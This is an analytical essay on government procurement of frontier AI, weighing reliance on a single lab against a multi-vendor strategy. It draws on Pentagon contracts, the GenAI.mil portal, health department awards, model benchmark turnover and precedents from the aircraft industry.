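# One AI lab or several: how governments should buy frontier AI

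## What governments buy from AI labs, and how the contracts work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, usually called labs, make them. Four appear repeatedly in American government contracts: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), which merged with the rocket company SpaceX in 2026. Agencies want the models for ordinary office work, such as summarising documents and writing software, and for work with no civilian equivalent, such as intelligence analysis and military planning.

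A government that buys frontier AI has to decide how many labs to buy from. It can treat one as a national champion, which is a domestic company that the state favours with contracts, money, access or protection because it expects the company to serve national aims. It can follow a multi-vendor strategy, buying comparable products from several companies so that none becomes indispensable. Or it can mix the two, for instance by giving one lab most of the work and keeping a second on standby.

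A contract with a single supplier may or may not have involved competition. In a sole-source award, an agency gives a contract to one company without competitive bids. But an agency can also choose one supplier after a competition. In the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of awards, the Air Force chose one of twelve bidders to replace the avionics in its T-6A training aircraft. On the same day, the Navy announced a $467 million contract that it had opened to competition, though only one company made an offer.

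The avionics contract also shows that a headline figure can far exceed the money committed. The contract had a ceiling of $2.18 billion, the most that the Air Force may spend under it, but the Air Force obligated, or legally committed, only $8.8 million at signing.

### How a model reaches an agency

One route is the prototype "other transaction" agreement, which the Pentagon used for its first large deals with the labs. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) defines it as a flexible but legally binding instrument that funds research and prototypes without all the rules that govern ordinary contracts. These agreements are attractive because they are fast, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. They can also reduce competition, because an agency that likes a prototype can sometimes order full production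 from the same company without holding a new contest. The Military Sealift Command did this in June 2025, when it gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton wireless-network work worth up to $96 million.

Civilian agencies more often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing office. Its Multiple Award Schedule works like a catalogue. GSA settles terms with a company once, and any agency can then order. GSA (2025) added ChatGPT in August 2025 under its OneGov programme, at a nominal price. xAI had put its "Grok for Government" products on sale through GSA in July, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

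The remaining routes go through a middleman. Cloud companies host a lab's models in data centres that the government already trusts, and integrators build a lab's model into a larger system that they sell under their own name. An agency that gets its model in either way does not need a contract with the lab. Anthropic has used both routes. Its Claude Gov models, built for national security customers, run on Amazon Web Services, and the data-analysis company Palantir put Claude into military workflows on classified networks. The Pentagon had several such arrangements by mid-2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), offered commands and headquarters staff a range of models through an Army workspace powered by the company Ask Sage, and embedded others in data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System.

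However it buys, the agency has to judge a product that can change while in use. GAO, Congress's auditor, found old problems in federal AI buying, such as securing data rights and getting enough competition, and newer concerns, including that a model's performance may degrade over time.

### The Pentagon's 2025 awards

CDAO announced its agreement with OpenAI on 16 June 2025 and its agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. The terms in the June list and in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) are the same for each company: a fixed-amount prototype agreement with a value of $200 million, an estimated completion date of July 2026, and $1,999,998 obligated at signing. (The July list has "AIQ Phase LLC" where CDAO's own announcement has xAI, so this is evidently the company through which xAI signed.)

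The four ceilings add up to $800 million and the four obligations to just under $8 million, about 1% of that total. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the rest depended on options CDAO was free not to exercise. When the OpenAI deal was announced, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted its one-year schedule with other big technology contracts, which have huge headline values, run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the money.

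HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a contract database's record of the OpenAI deal, shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. Total obligations were still $2.0 million, and the deal's recorded potential value had risen by only one dollar. The extension brought OpenAI's end date close to those of Anthropic and Google. Anthropic had described its agreement as a two-year one from the start, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, for Anthropic, and *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*, for Google, both list an end date of 14 July 2027. Neither record has an entry later than August 2025, so they don't show what the Pentagon paid those two companies afterwards. Public databases may also omit payments for classified work, so $2.0 million is a minimum for OpenAI's earnings under the agreement.

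US Cyber Command committed more money in a much less well-known deal, a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" signed in October 2025. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists the full $3.5 million as obligated. OpenAI said its annual revenue was about $10 billion when it won the earlier award, so even that award's full $200 million ceiling would have been about 2% of a year's sales.

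The notices describe the labs' work only as "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", and *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the aim was agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The companies gave some detail. OpenAI mentioned proactive cyber defence and the analysis of acquisition data, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. Google offered its own AI chips through its cloud, along with ready-made agents. Anthropic planned prototypes that it would fine-tune (train further) on the Pentagon's data.

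The fullest account of the terms is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon bought more than software, as all four agreements include a two-way information-sharing clause. The labs could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on those plans, brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

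The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the labs' forecasts so far contain little evidence. Her objection applies whether a government buys from one lab or four. Buying from four at least lets officials compare the companies' forecasts, but it also gives four companies access to military plans.

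Later versions of the agreements added products to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, and the government blacked out the descriptions. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, accompanied the company's move onto classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and has a section on "System Oversight" that the government redacted in full. The documents The Intercept received for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

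Two of the OpenAI documents contain a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a military instruction. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts and that the final agreement has no such term. A further report by The Intercept (2026) noted that its request for the documents had excluded drafts and that none of the released papers is marked as a draft.

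### Classified networks and the staff portal

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which has called itself the War Department since September 2025, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7, an informal name for systems that hold even more sensitive material. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic after a dispute over permitted uses.

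Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, presented the list as a deliberate move to several suppliers. He called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The one partner was Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven.

Only three of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, were established makers of frontier models that might substitute for Claude, and all three held 2025 awards. Michael sorted the eight into sellers of proprietary models, open-source developers and infrastructure companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely for their clouds, and NVIDIA is mainly a chipmaker. Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet announced a commercial product, according to SiliconANGLE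 (2026). Some of the eight were still finalising their contracts when the Pentagon announced the agreements, and the department did not say when the models would be available or disclose any payments. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had still released virtually no details of the contracts.

The record is clearer for unclassified work. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, the portal through which its staff use commercial AI models. It was intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok went live on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The same dispute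 kept Claude off the portal during that period.

So the portal depended on one lab's models for nearly nine months, while its use grew quickly. More than 1.3 million people had used it by 1 May and almost 1.7 million by early July, Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

Much of the delay seems to have come from approvals. OpenAI had a Pentagon agreement in June 2025. A year later it promised a debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026), but it missed that date by almost two months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that months of security testing preceded the launch. Both newcomers had to clear Impact Level 5, the standard for sensitive but unclassified data. A contract lets a lab start that process, but staff can switch to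 its model only after the lab completes it.

### Counting suppliers

The number of companies with contracts is therefore a poor guide to how many a government really uses. Economists have a simple correction, the effective number of suppliers. Write each supplier's share of the work as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up, and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four vendors each have a quarter of the work, the effective number of vendors is 1 / (4 × 0.0625), or 4. If one vendor has 90% and the other three have 3.3% each, the squared shares are 0.81 for the leader and about 0.001 for each of the others. These add up to 0.813, so the effective number is 1.23, and in practice the buyer has little more than one supplier. Even if the leader has 70% and the others have 10% each, the effective number is only 1.9.

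The effective number of suppliers depends on how their shares are measured. The Pentagon's 2025 awards had an effective number of exactly 4, based on the money it obligated at signing. The number based on the models available on GenAI.mil was 1 from December 2025 until the end of August 2026. Since then, it could be anywhere from 1 to 3, depending on which model people choose. It seems more likely to have started near 1, because well over a million users were already used to Gemini.

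The measure also doesn't account for whether a vendor with 3% of the work could quickly take over the other 97%, which is what matters in a crisis. And it counts two labs as two suppliers even if both run on the same company's cloud, where a single failure could stop them both.

Dawson, Denford and Desouza (2026) have tracked AI contracts across the federal government since 2022. Their *Federal AI Spending in 2026* reports that the obligated total rose from $675 million to $7.2 billion between 2024 and 2026, while the potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. By 2026 agencies had committed about 8% of the potential value, a low share but well above the 1% that the labs got at signing. The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of the potential value, so evidence about American AI buying is mostly about the Pentagon.

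About 87% of the vendors hold only one or two contracts. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) treats this as a sign that the government is still experimenting. That may be right, but having many vendors does not prevent concentration. If one vendor has 90% of the money and a hundred others split the remaining 10% equally, the effective number is again 1.23. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the dominant companies by total contract value, and none of them is a frontier lab. ExecutiveGov counts a $10 billion Army award to Palantir among the largest defence AI contracts of fiscal 2025. That is fifty times the ceiling that each lab received.

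One supplier's share has been measured in a small part of the market. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir won $27 million in fiscal 2025 through "commercial solutions openings", a simplified method for buying new commercial technology. That was 40% of the unclassified money the Pentagon spent this way. Since no rival won more than Palantir, the effective number of suppliers must lie between about 2.8 and 6.25. These figures cover new commercial technology in general, not only AI, and the total spent this way was less than $70 million.

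None of these figures shows the labs' own shares, and contract data may never show them. When a command pays Palantir for Maven, the data record the payment as Palantir's, even if Claude is the model that processes the documents. To work out how many labs the government depends on, an analyst would need usage logs showing how much work each agency sends to each model.

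## The case for backing one lab

People who want governments to rely on one lab propose different things. An agency can buy all its AI from one company while that company's rivals keep selling to other customers. A state can go further and put public money into a single domestic lab. The most ambitious proposal is to merge the leading labs into one national project. An argument for a merger may not justify buying from one company, so it helps to know which proposal an author has in mind.

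### Pooling computing power and talent

The best-known case for concentration comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans).

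Part of the argument is that a single lab would make better use of scarce chips and researchers. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few researchers know how to use them. When several labs compete, each buys its own chips, and its researchers may spend months on a problem that a rival has already solved in secret. Aschenbrenner wanted to bring together the West's best scientists, give them every available chip and move a core team of a few hundred people to a secure site. This would speed up development, which mattered because he thought a lead of months might decide a military conflict.

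By a rough calculation, merging labs could speed up AI development by a year. Suppose four labs have equal computing power, and the largest training runs grow fourfold every year. If the labs merged and put all their computing power into one run, they could do next year's run now. That would be a large gain if months can be decisive. But the labs would gain the year only once, and a merged lab may settle on a worse method than four separate labs would find by trying different ones.

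Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He did not ask the government to choose between OpenAI and Google. The merged project might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies would go back to developing civilian products privately. He described his main claim as a forecast, not a recommendation, though he also called the project the only sane option.

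The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar-sounding proposal in November 2024. It urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024) to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that equals or beats humans at every kind of thinking. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk.

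The Commission's recommendation doesn't require a single organisation, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests one. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so Congress could adopt the whole recommendation and still have contracts with four competing labs. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for it ahead of others.

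In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's predictions against events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up but the political ones were not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. This verdict is provisional, since some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later. Aschenbrenner has meanwhile moved into finance, with a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presents a year's research on how to set up and secure a national project, and warns that doing so would not be easy.

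Even if the pooling argument is right, it has little bearing on ordinary purchasing. When the Pentagon signs with one lab instead of four, the other three keep their chips and researchers. The contracts are also too small relative to a leading American lab's revenue to change much about what it can build.

### One chain of command

Aschenbrenner cared at least as much about who would give the orders. If superintelligence is a weapon, then a private lab's chief executive would hold military power that no voter had granted. Aschenbrenner compared this to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, the argument goes, while the labs' own governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (This is probably a reference to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in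 November 2023, only for Altman to return within days.)

This argument also applies to agencies that just want a chatbot. With one supplier, officials have one contract to enforce, one set of usage rules to learn and one company to call when the model goes wrong. They can also get to know that company well enough to notice when it is misleading them.

I think the everyday version is weaker than it looks.

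A single supplier is easy to identify but hard to punish if the agency has no replacement. Buying from one lab also doesn't always make it clear who is responsible. When Claude runs inside Palantir's Maven, a bad answer might come from the model, the data Palantir supplied or the way the two were combined, and each company can blame the other. A direct contract with the lab would help clarify responsibility, however many labs the Pentagon used.

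The stronger version of the case depends on public control, which a purchase does not provide. If an agency buys everything from one lab, a chief executive still controls that lab. Aschenbrenner's own plan is open to the same objection. Private companies help build parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and Aschenbrenner conceded that the proposed AI project would be far more private than that.

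*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government develops AGI under its direct control. That would settle who is in charge, but the paper still identifies four priorities and seven safety features that such a project would need to reduce its risks. Aschenbrenner saw part of the difficulty too. The original Manhattan Project was secret even from Congress and the vice president, and to avoid a repeat the essay suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. (Aschenbrenner's further claims, that a single project would be easier to protect from spies and could afford to slow down for safety, concern the spread of dangerous capabilities more than purchasing.)

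### Adapting one model to government work

The integration argument does apply to ordinary purchasing. Each time an agency adds a model, security staff have to approve it, engineers have to connect it to the agency's data, and employees have to learn where it fails. An agency that clears only one lab does this work once. ChatGPT's slow arrival on GenAI.mil shows how long it can take.

The work also multiplies with the number of tasks. If an agency uses AI in 50 workflows and wants each to run on any of four models, it has 200 combinations to test instead of 50, and it has to repeat 50 of those tests whenever a lab releases a new version. The agency can use the same test questions for every model, but instructions that work well with one model often need rewriting for another, and engineers who divide their time among four models will know each less well.

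An agency can put a lot of work into one model, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned with Elsa, its internal chatbot, which used Claude. In March 2026 the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), disabled its employees' access to Claude after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products endanger national security. In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, one FDA employee said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The FDA began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini.

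Those 18 months suggest that adapting a model to an agency's work is slow and valuable, as supporters of a single supplier believe. But they also show how much an agency can lose when it has adapted only one model.

### The health department's award to Anthropic

HHS later made the integration argument itself in an official notice. A court had blocked enforcement of the ban on Claude from 2 April, and GSA had restored Anthropic's products to its own systems and catalogue the next day, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By October HHS was treating Claude as an essential service.

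On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it intended to give Anthropic a sole-source award, as FedScoop reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). HHS described it as a limited award to keep Claude running until the department could hold a competition. Anthropic's discounted deal with federal agencies was due to end on 31 October. FedScoop did not report the award's value, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions.

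HHS justified the award by saying that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarisation, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, told FedScoop that these are fairly general chatbot services and questioned whether they could justify a sole-source award. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence, and argued that if switching had become too expensive or troublesome, HHS had negotiated badly despite plenty of warnings.

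The department's history supports Tillipman. HHS had given its staff ChatGPT a couple of months before it gave them Claude in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. It had also cut Claude off in March, and the FDA had turned to Gemini for similar work. HHS said it required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". No other company can supply that, but only because of how HHS defined the requirement, and the same kind of definition could make any incumbent the only eligible supplier.

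A short award to prevent a gap in service is still easier to defend than a long one, and HHS said it would eventually sign agreements with several labs after a competition. In October it was unclear whether that competition had begun. Eight days after the notice, GSA announced new government-wide terms for Claude, with 40% off usage charges and no minimum purchase, as FedScoop reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Those terms may have made a separate HHS award less necessary.

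There is no sign that anyone at HHS set out to make Anthropic a champion. The department got Claude at a nominal price, alongside a competitor, and came to depend on it. Something similar happened at the Pentagon, with Claude on classified networks and Gemini on the staff portal. A government that deliberately chooses a champion can compare the candidates, publish its reasons and negotiate concessions such as a cap on prices, but one that drifts into depending on whichever lab it cleared first gets no such concessions. Of the main arguments for backing one lab, only the one about integration helps to justify this kind of dependence, and it would apply equally to any other lab that had arrived first.

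### A domestic firm to match foreign rivals

National champions chosen by governments are easier to find outside the United States. *FTC Chair Khan* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Mintz, notes that supporters want these firms to make the country more competitive abroad, and that some want competition authorities to treat them more leniently.

France and Canada have each backed a domestic lab, but on different terms. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the Paris lab Mistral that sets the terms for later orders. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, which run on French infrastructure. The ministry did not publish a total value. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised the Toronto lab Cohere a subsidy of up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in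 a new Canadian data centre. It followed this in August 2025 with a memorandum of understanding on using Cohere's AI in the public service.

The Canadian sum would be small for OpenAI, but it was about a third of the US$500 million that Cohere had raised from investors in July 2024. So the pooling argument has more force in a smaller country, where the state can noticeably increase what its lab is able to build. The alternatives are different as well. Washington can choose among several American labs at or near the frontier. Ottawa and Paris have few domestic candidates, and if they don't support one they will probably depend on foreign companies. (South Korea has used a contest to choose which labs to support.)

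Airbus is the best precedent for this kind of support. Large aircraft cost so much to develop that the world market has traditionally had room for only two producers, according to *Lina Khan’s Defective Critique of Boeing as “National Champion”* (2024) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. European governments spent billions of dollars to make sure that one of them was European. Airbus's market share rose from 16% in the late 1980s to a third in 1997, and it has gained on Boeing since. ITIF doubts that Airbus could have entered the market without the subsidies.

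But even ITIF, which was defending Boeing against the charge that it was a coddled champion, does not recommend the model. Governments that sponsor a company tend to interfere in its decisions, and ITIF attributes part of Airbus's later success to its sponsors gradually withdrawing. Subsidies also don't guarantee success. China has spent $75 billion on its aircraft maker, COMAC, which ITIF still describes as nascent. And frontier AI does not yet look like a market with room for only two companies. Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading players, but in 2026 the United States alone had at least four labs selling frontier models to the government.

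### Picking the wrong firm

A government that backs one lab may back the wrong one. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, raised this problem in a March 2024 speech. Mintz reports that she argued Japan and Europe had protected national champions that later fell behind, while US lawsuits against IBM and AT&T led to the personal computer industry. She said that monopolies may deliver small improvements but that breakthroughs have historically come from outsiders.

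Brookings applied the same point to AI, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek were all disruptive start-ups when they made their breakthroughs. OpenAI and Anthropic also relied on large investments from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which complicates the evidence. Still, an official choosing a champion in 2015 would probably have chosen Google, and could not have chosen Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

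Supporters of a single supplier can reasonably reply that a government buying AI does not have to spot the winner early, because millions of private customers have already tried the products. It can choose the current leader and reconsider in a few years. How well this works depends on how often the lead changes and whether the agency can switch suppliers. HHS's notice gives reason to doubt that it can.

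Aschenbrenner's merger would include all the leading labs, so governments would not have to choose between them. Officials would still have to run the project well, and the history in his essay gives reasons to doubt that they would. In the early days of American atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and a government committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner admitted he had no confidence that a government AI project would be competent, but the alternative seemed worse to him.

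### Boeing and the complacent champion

Khan called Boeing the best example of why a national champion strategy can be "catastrophic", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Khan Says Boeing Monopoly Makes It ‘Too Big to Fail’* (2024). Boeing became the only American maker of large airliners when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Khan argued that, without a domestic competitor, it cut back on innovation and quality and came to treat its skilled workers as a cost. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, and in 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight. Khan also argued that Boeing had become so important that foreign governments could use it to influence American policy.

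ITIF disputed almost all of this. Four of the five FTC commissioners who reviewed the merger had concluded that McDonnell Douglas was no longer a meaningful competitor in airliners. The Pentagon supported the deal for defence reasons. Above all, Boeing always faced competition, and Airbus was taking its customers throughout the decline in Boeing's quality. ITIF found it more plausible that managers from McDonnell Douglas had brought a cost-cutting culture to Boeing.

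ITIF's account of what happened in 1997 is more convincing than Khan's. Khan has since softened her position, telling the economist Paul Krugman in *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026) that a lack of competition "probably played a role" at Boeing and that a change of internal culture was another factor. But ITIF's reply does little to support backing a champion. Airbus, the more successful champion, had to compete with Boeing, and if Boeing declined despite having a strong rival, a company with no rival could do worse.

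The case for backing one AI lab, then, depends on whether that lab would still have to compete. A lab that won every federal contract would still have to win over businesses and consumers, who provide far more revenue than the government and can leave more easily. That should keep its general models from stagnating. A merged national lab would lose this pressure, at least during the emergency period that Aschenbrenner had in mind. Its remaining rivals would be mostly Chinese, and American agencies could not credibly threaten to buy from them.

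Commercial competition also does less to maintain the quality of products and services that only governments use, such as versions for classified networks, adaptations to military data and engineers with security clearances. Private customers never see these, so they cannot complain or switch labs if the quality slips. An agency with only one cleared lab would have little to compare that lab's work with.

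## The case for buying from several labs

In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", Claude, on its classified networks. He thought it would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because the department might have been relying on a model that fell behind, and the industry's leader changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

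The argument suited Michael because he was close to finishing the military's move off Claude, but it can be checked against rankings of AI models. Supporters of buying from several labs also argue that a second lab could keep an agency working when the first one fails, and that spreading purchases may make a government safer from any single company.

### How often the lead changes

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, took first place with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was tied with Astra for first. By mid-November, each company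 had a new top model, and the two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied. The top of the index had changed three times in under three months, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs were meant to last a year or two.

Some of this movement is noise. Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between September and October, and Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166, presumably because Epoch had added test results. Those shifts are as large as the gaps between the leading models. Epoch's index and a competing one from the firm Artificial Analysis also had different leaders in the first week of September. Artificial Analysis changed its tests and weighting the day after Astra's release and still ranked Fable 5.1 first, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*.

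The leading companies change much less often than the leading models. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) notes that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, up to April 2025. Eighteen months later, the same three companies had made the top five models on Epoch's index, and only three points separated first place from fifth.

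An agency that bought only from OpenAI or only from Anthropic would therefore have lost little in autumn 2026. Whenever its lab fell behind, the lab trailed by a few points and caught up within a few weeks.

An agency that bought only from Google would have done worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Google came within three points of the leaders only in October, with Gemini 4 Argon. Google's Flash models are its smaller and faster ones, so the comparison may be a little unfair, but Mantell and Stewart say October was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. The Pentagon's staff portal ran on Gemini alone for most of the time between February and October. Michael had asked what would have happened if the department's only model had been Gemini and it had not kept up, and that seems to be roughly what happened on the portal.

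Turnover in the lead is therefore a better reason to insure against one lab falling behind than to keep switching to the leading lab. Approvals are too slow for that, as ChatGPT's late arrival on the portal showed. The Pentagon's new list is incomplete even as insurance, because it leaves out Anthropic, which had one of the two leading models in November.

The labs may also stop overtaking one another. Forethought expects the number of frontier labs to shrink, because training costs keep rising and because the first lab to automate AI research could get far ahead of the rest. A buyer would then want the leader's model above all, and contracts with other labs would be useful mainly as backup or for bargaining.

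### Equal scores, unequal work

Two models with the same overall score can differ a great deal on a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which describes tests of six models on Epoch's own work, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two had roughly the same overall score on Epoch's index.

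In an earlier round of these tests, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If the two rounds are comparable, a tie turned into a 17-point gap within a month.

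However, the sample is only 11 tasks, so a 17-point gap is equivalent to about two tasks changing from complete failure to complete success. A research group's work also differs from a tax office's.

Other tests also find that models have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index, it trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. They built their benchmark around the work where they expect frontier AI to matter most, and deliberately left out government.

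Michael similarly said that users of Palantir's Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He had an interest in saying so, but an analyst who needs an answer in seconds could plausibly want a different model from one who needs a careful report.

Price complicates the choice further. On 9 November, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Nine days later, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its new model beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. An agency that looked only at the index and the price would have chosen OpenAI. For work like Epoch's, that model would have been noticeably worse, though cheap enough to run several times on each task.

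These differences support buying from several labs across a whole government, but they don't show that each office needs several. An office that tests the models on its own documents might reasonably choose one, as long as it repeats the tests from time to time.

### If a lab goes out of business

The number of labs also affects whether a government has to rescue one. In November 2025, comments by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the prospect of federal support for AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on 6 November that there would be no bailout. The United States had at least five major frontier companies, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place" (Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’* (2025)). The next day, officials said a financial backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's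 *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sacks had praised the same competition that August, in a post quoted in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He wrote that five American companies were competing hard and that the country had so far avoided a monopoly that would put all power in one entity, though he added that this could change.

The argument works for the economy as a whole, but an agency cannot switch to a lab it has not approved. If an agency runs essential work on one lab's model and that lab goes bankrupt, officials will have a strong reason to ask for a rescue, however many healthy competitors exist. Buying from several labs makes a promise of no bailouts easier to believe. Owning part of a lab would make it harder to believe, since the government would lose money when that lab lost customers. By June 2026, Sacks had left the White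 House post and was warning against federal stakes in AI companies, while President Trump hinted at support for them (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

Sacks also assumed that the labs would not fail together. But they might if investors lost confidence in AI, because several depend on outside money to pay for chips and data centres. Google would probably survive because it has a large advertising business. A buyer worried about bankruptcy should therefore look at how its suppliers earn money as well as how many there are.

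### When two models fail together

A model can also become unavailable even when its maker is doing well. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from accessing it, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that the only workable way to comply was to switch the model off for everyone. According to Louie's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, the order also covered Mythos 5, a related restricted model. An agency that already had another lab's model in place could have moved its work there.

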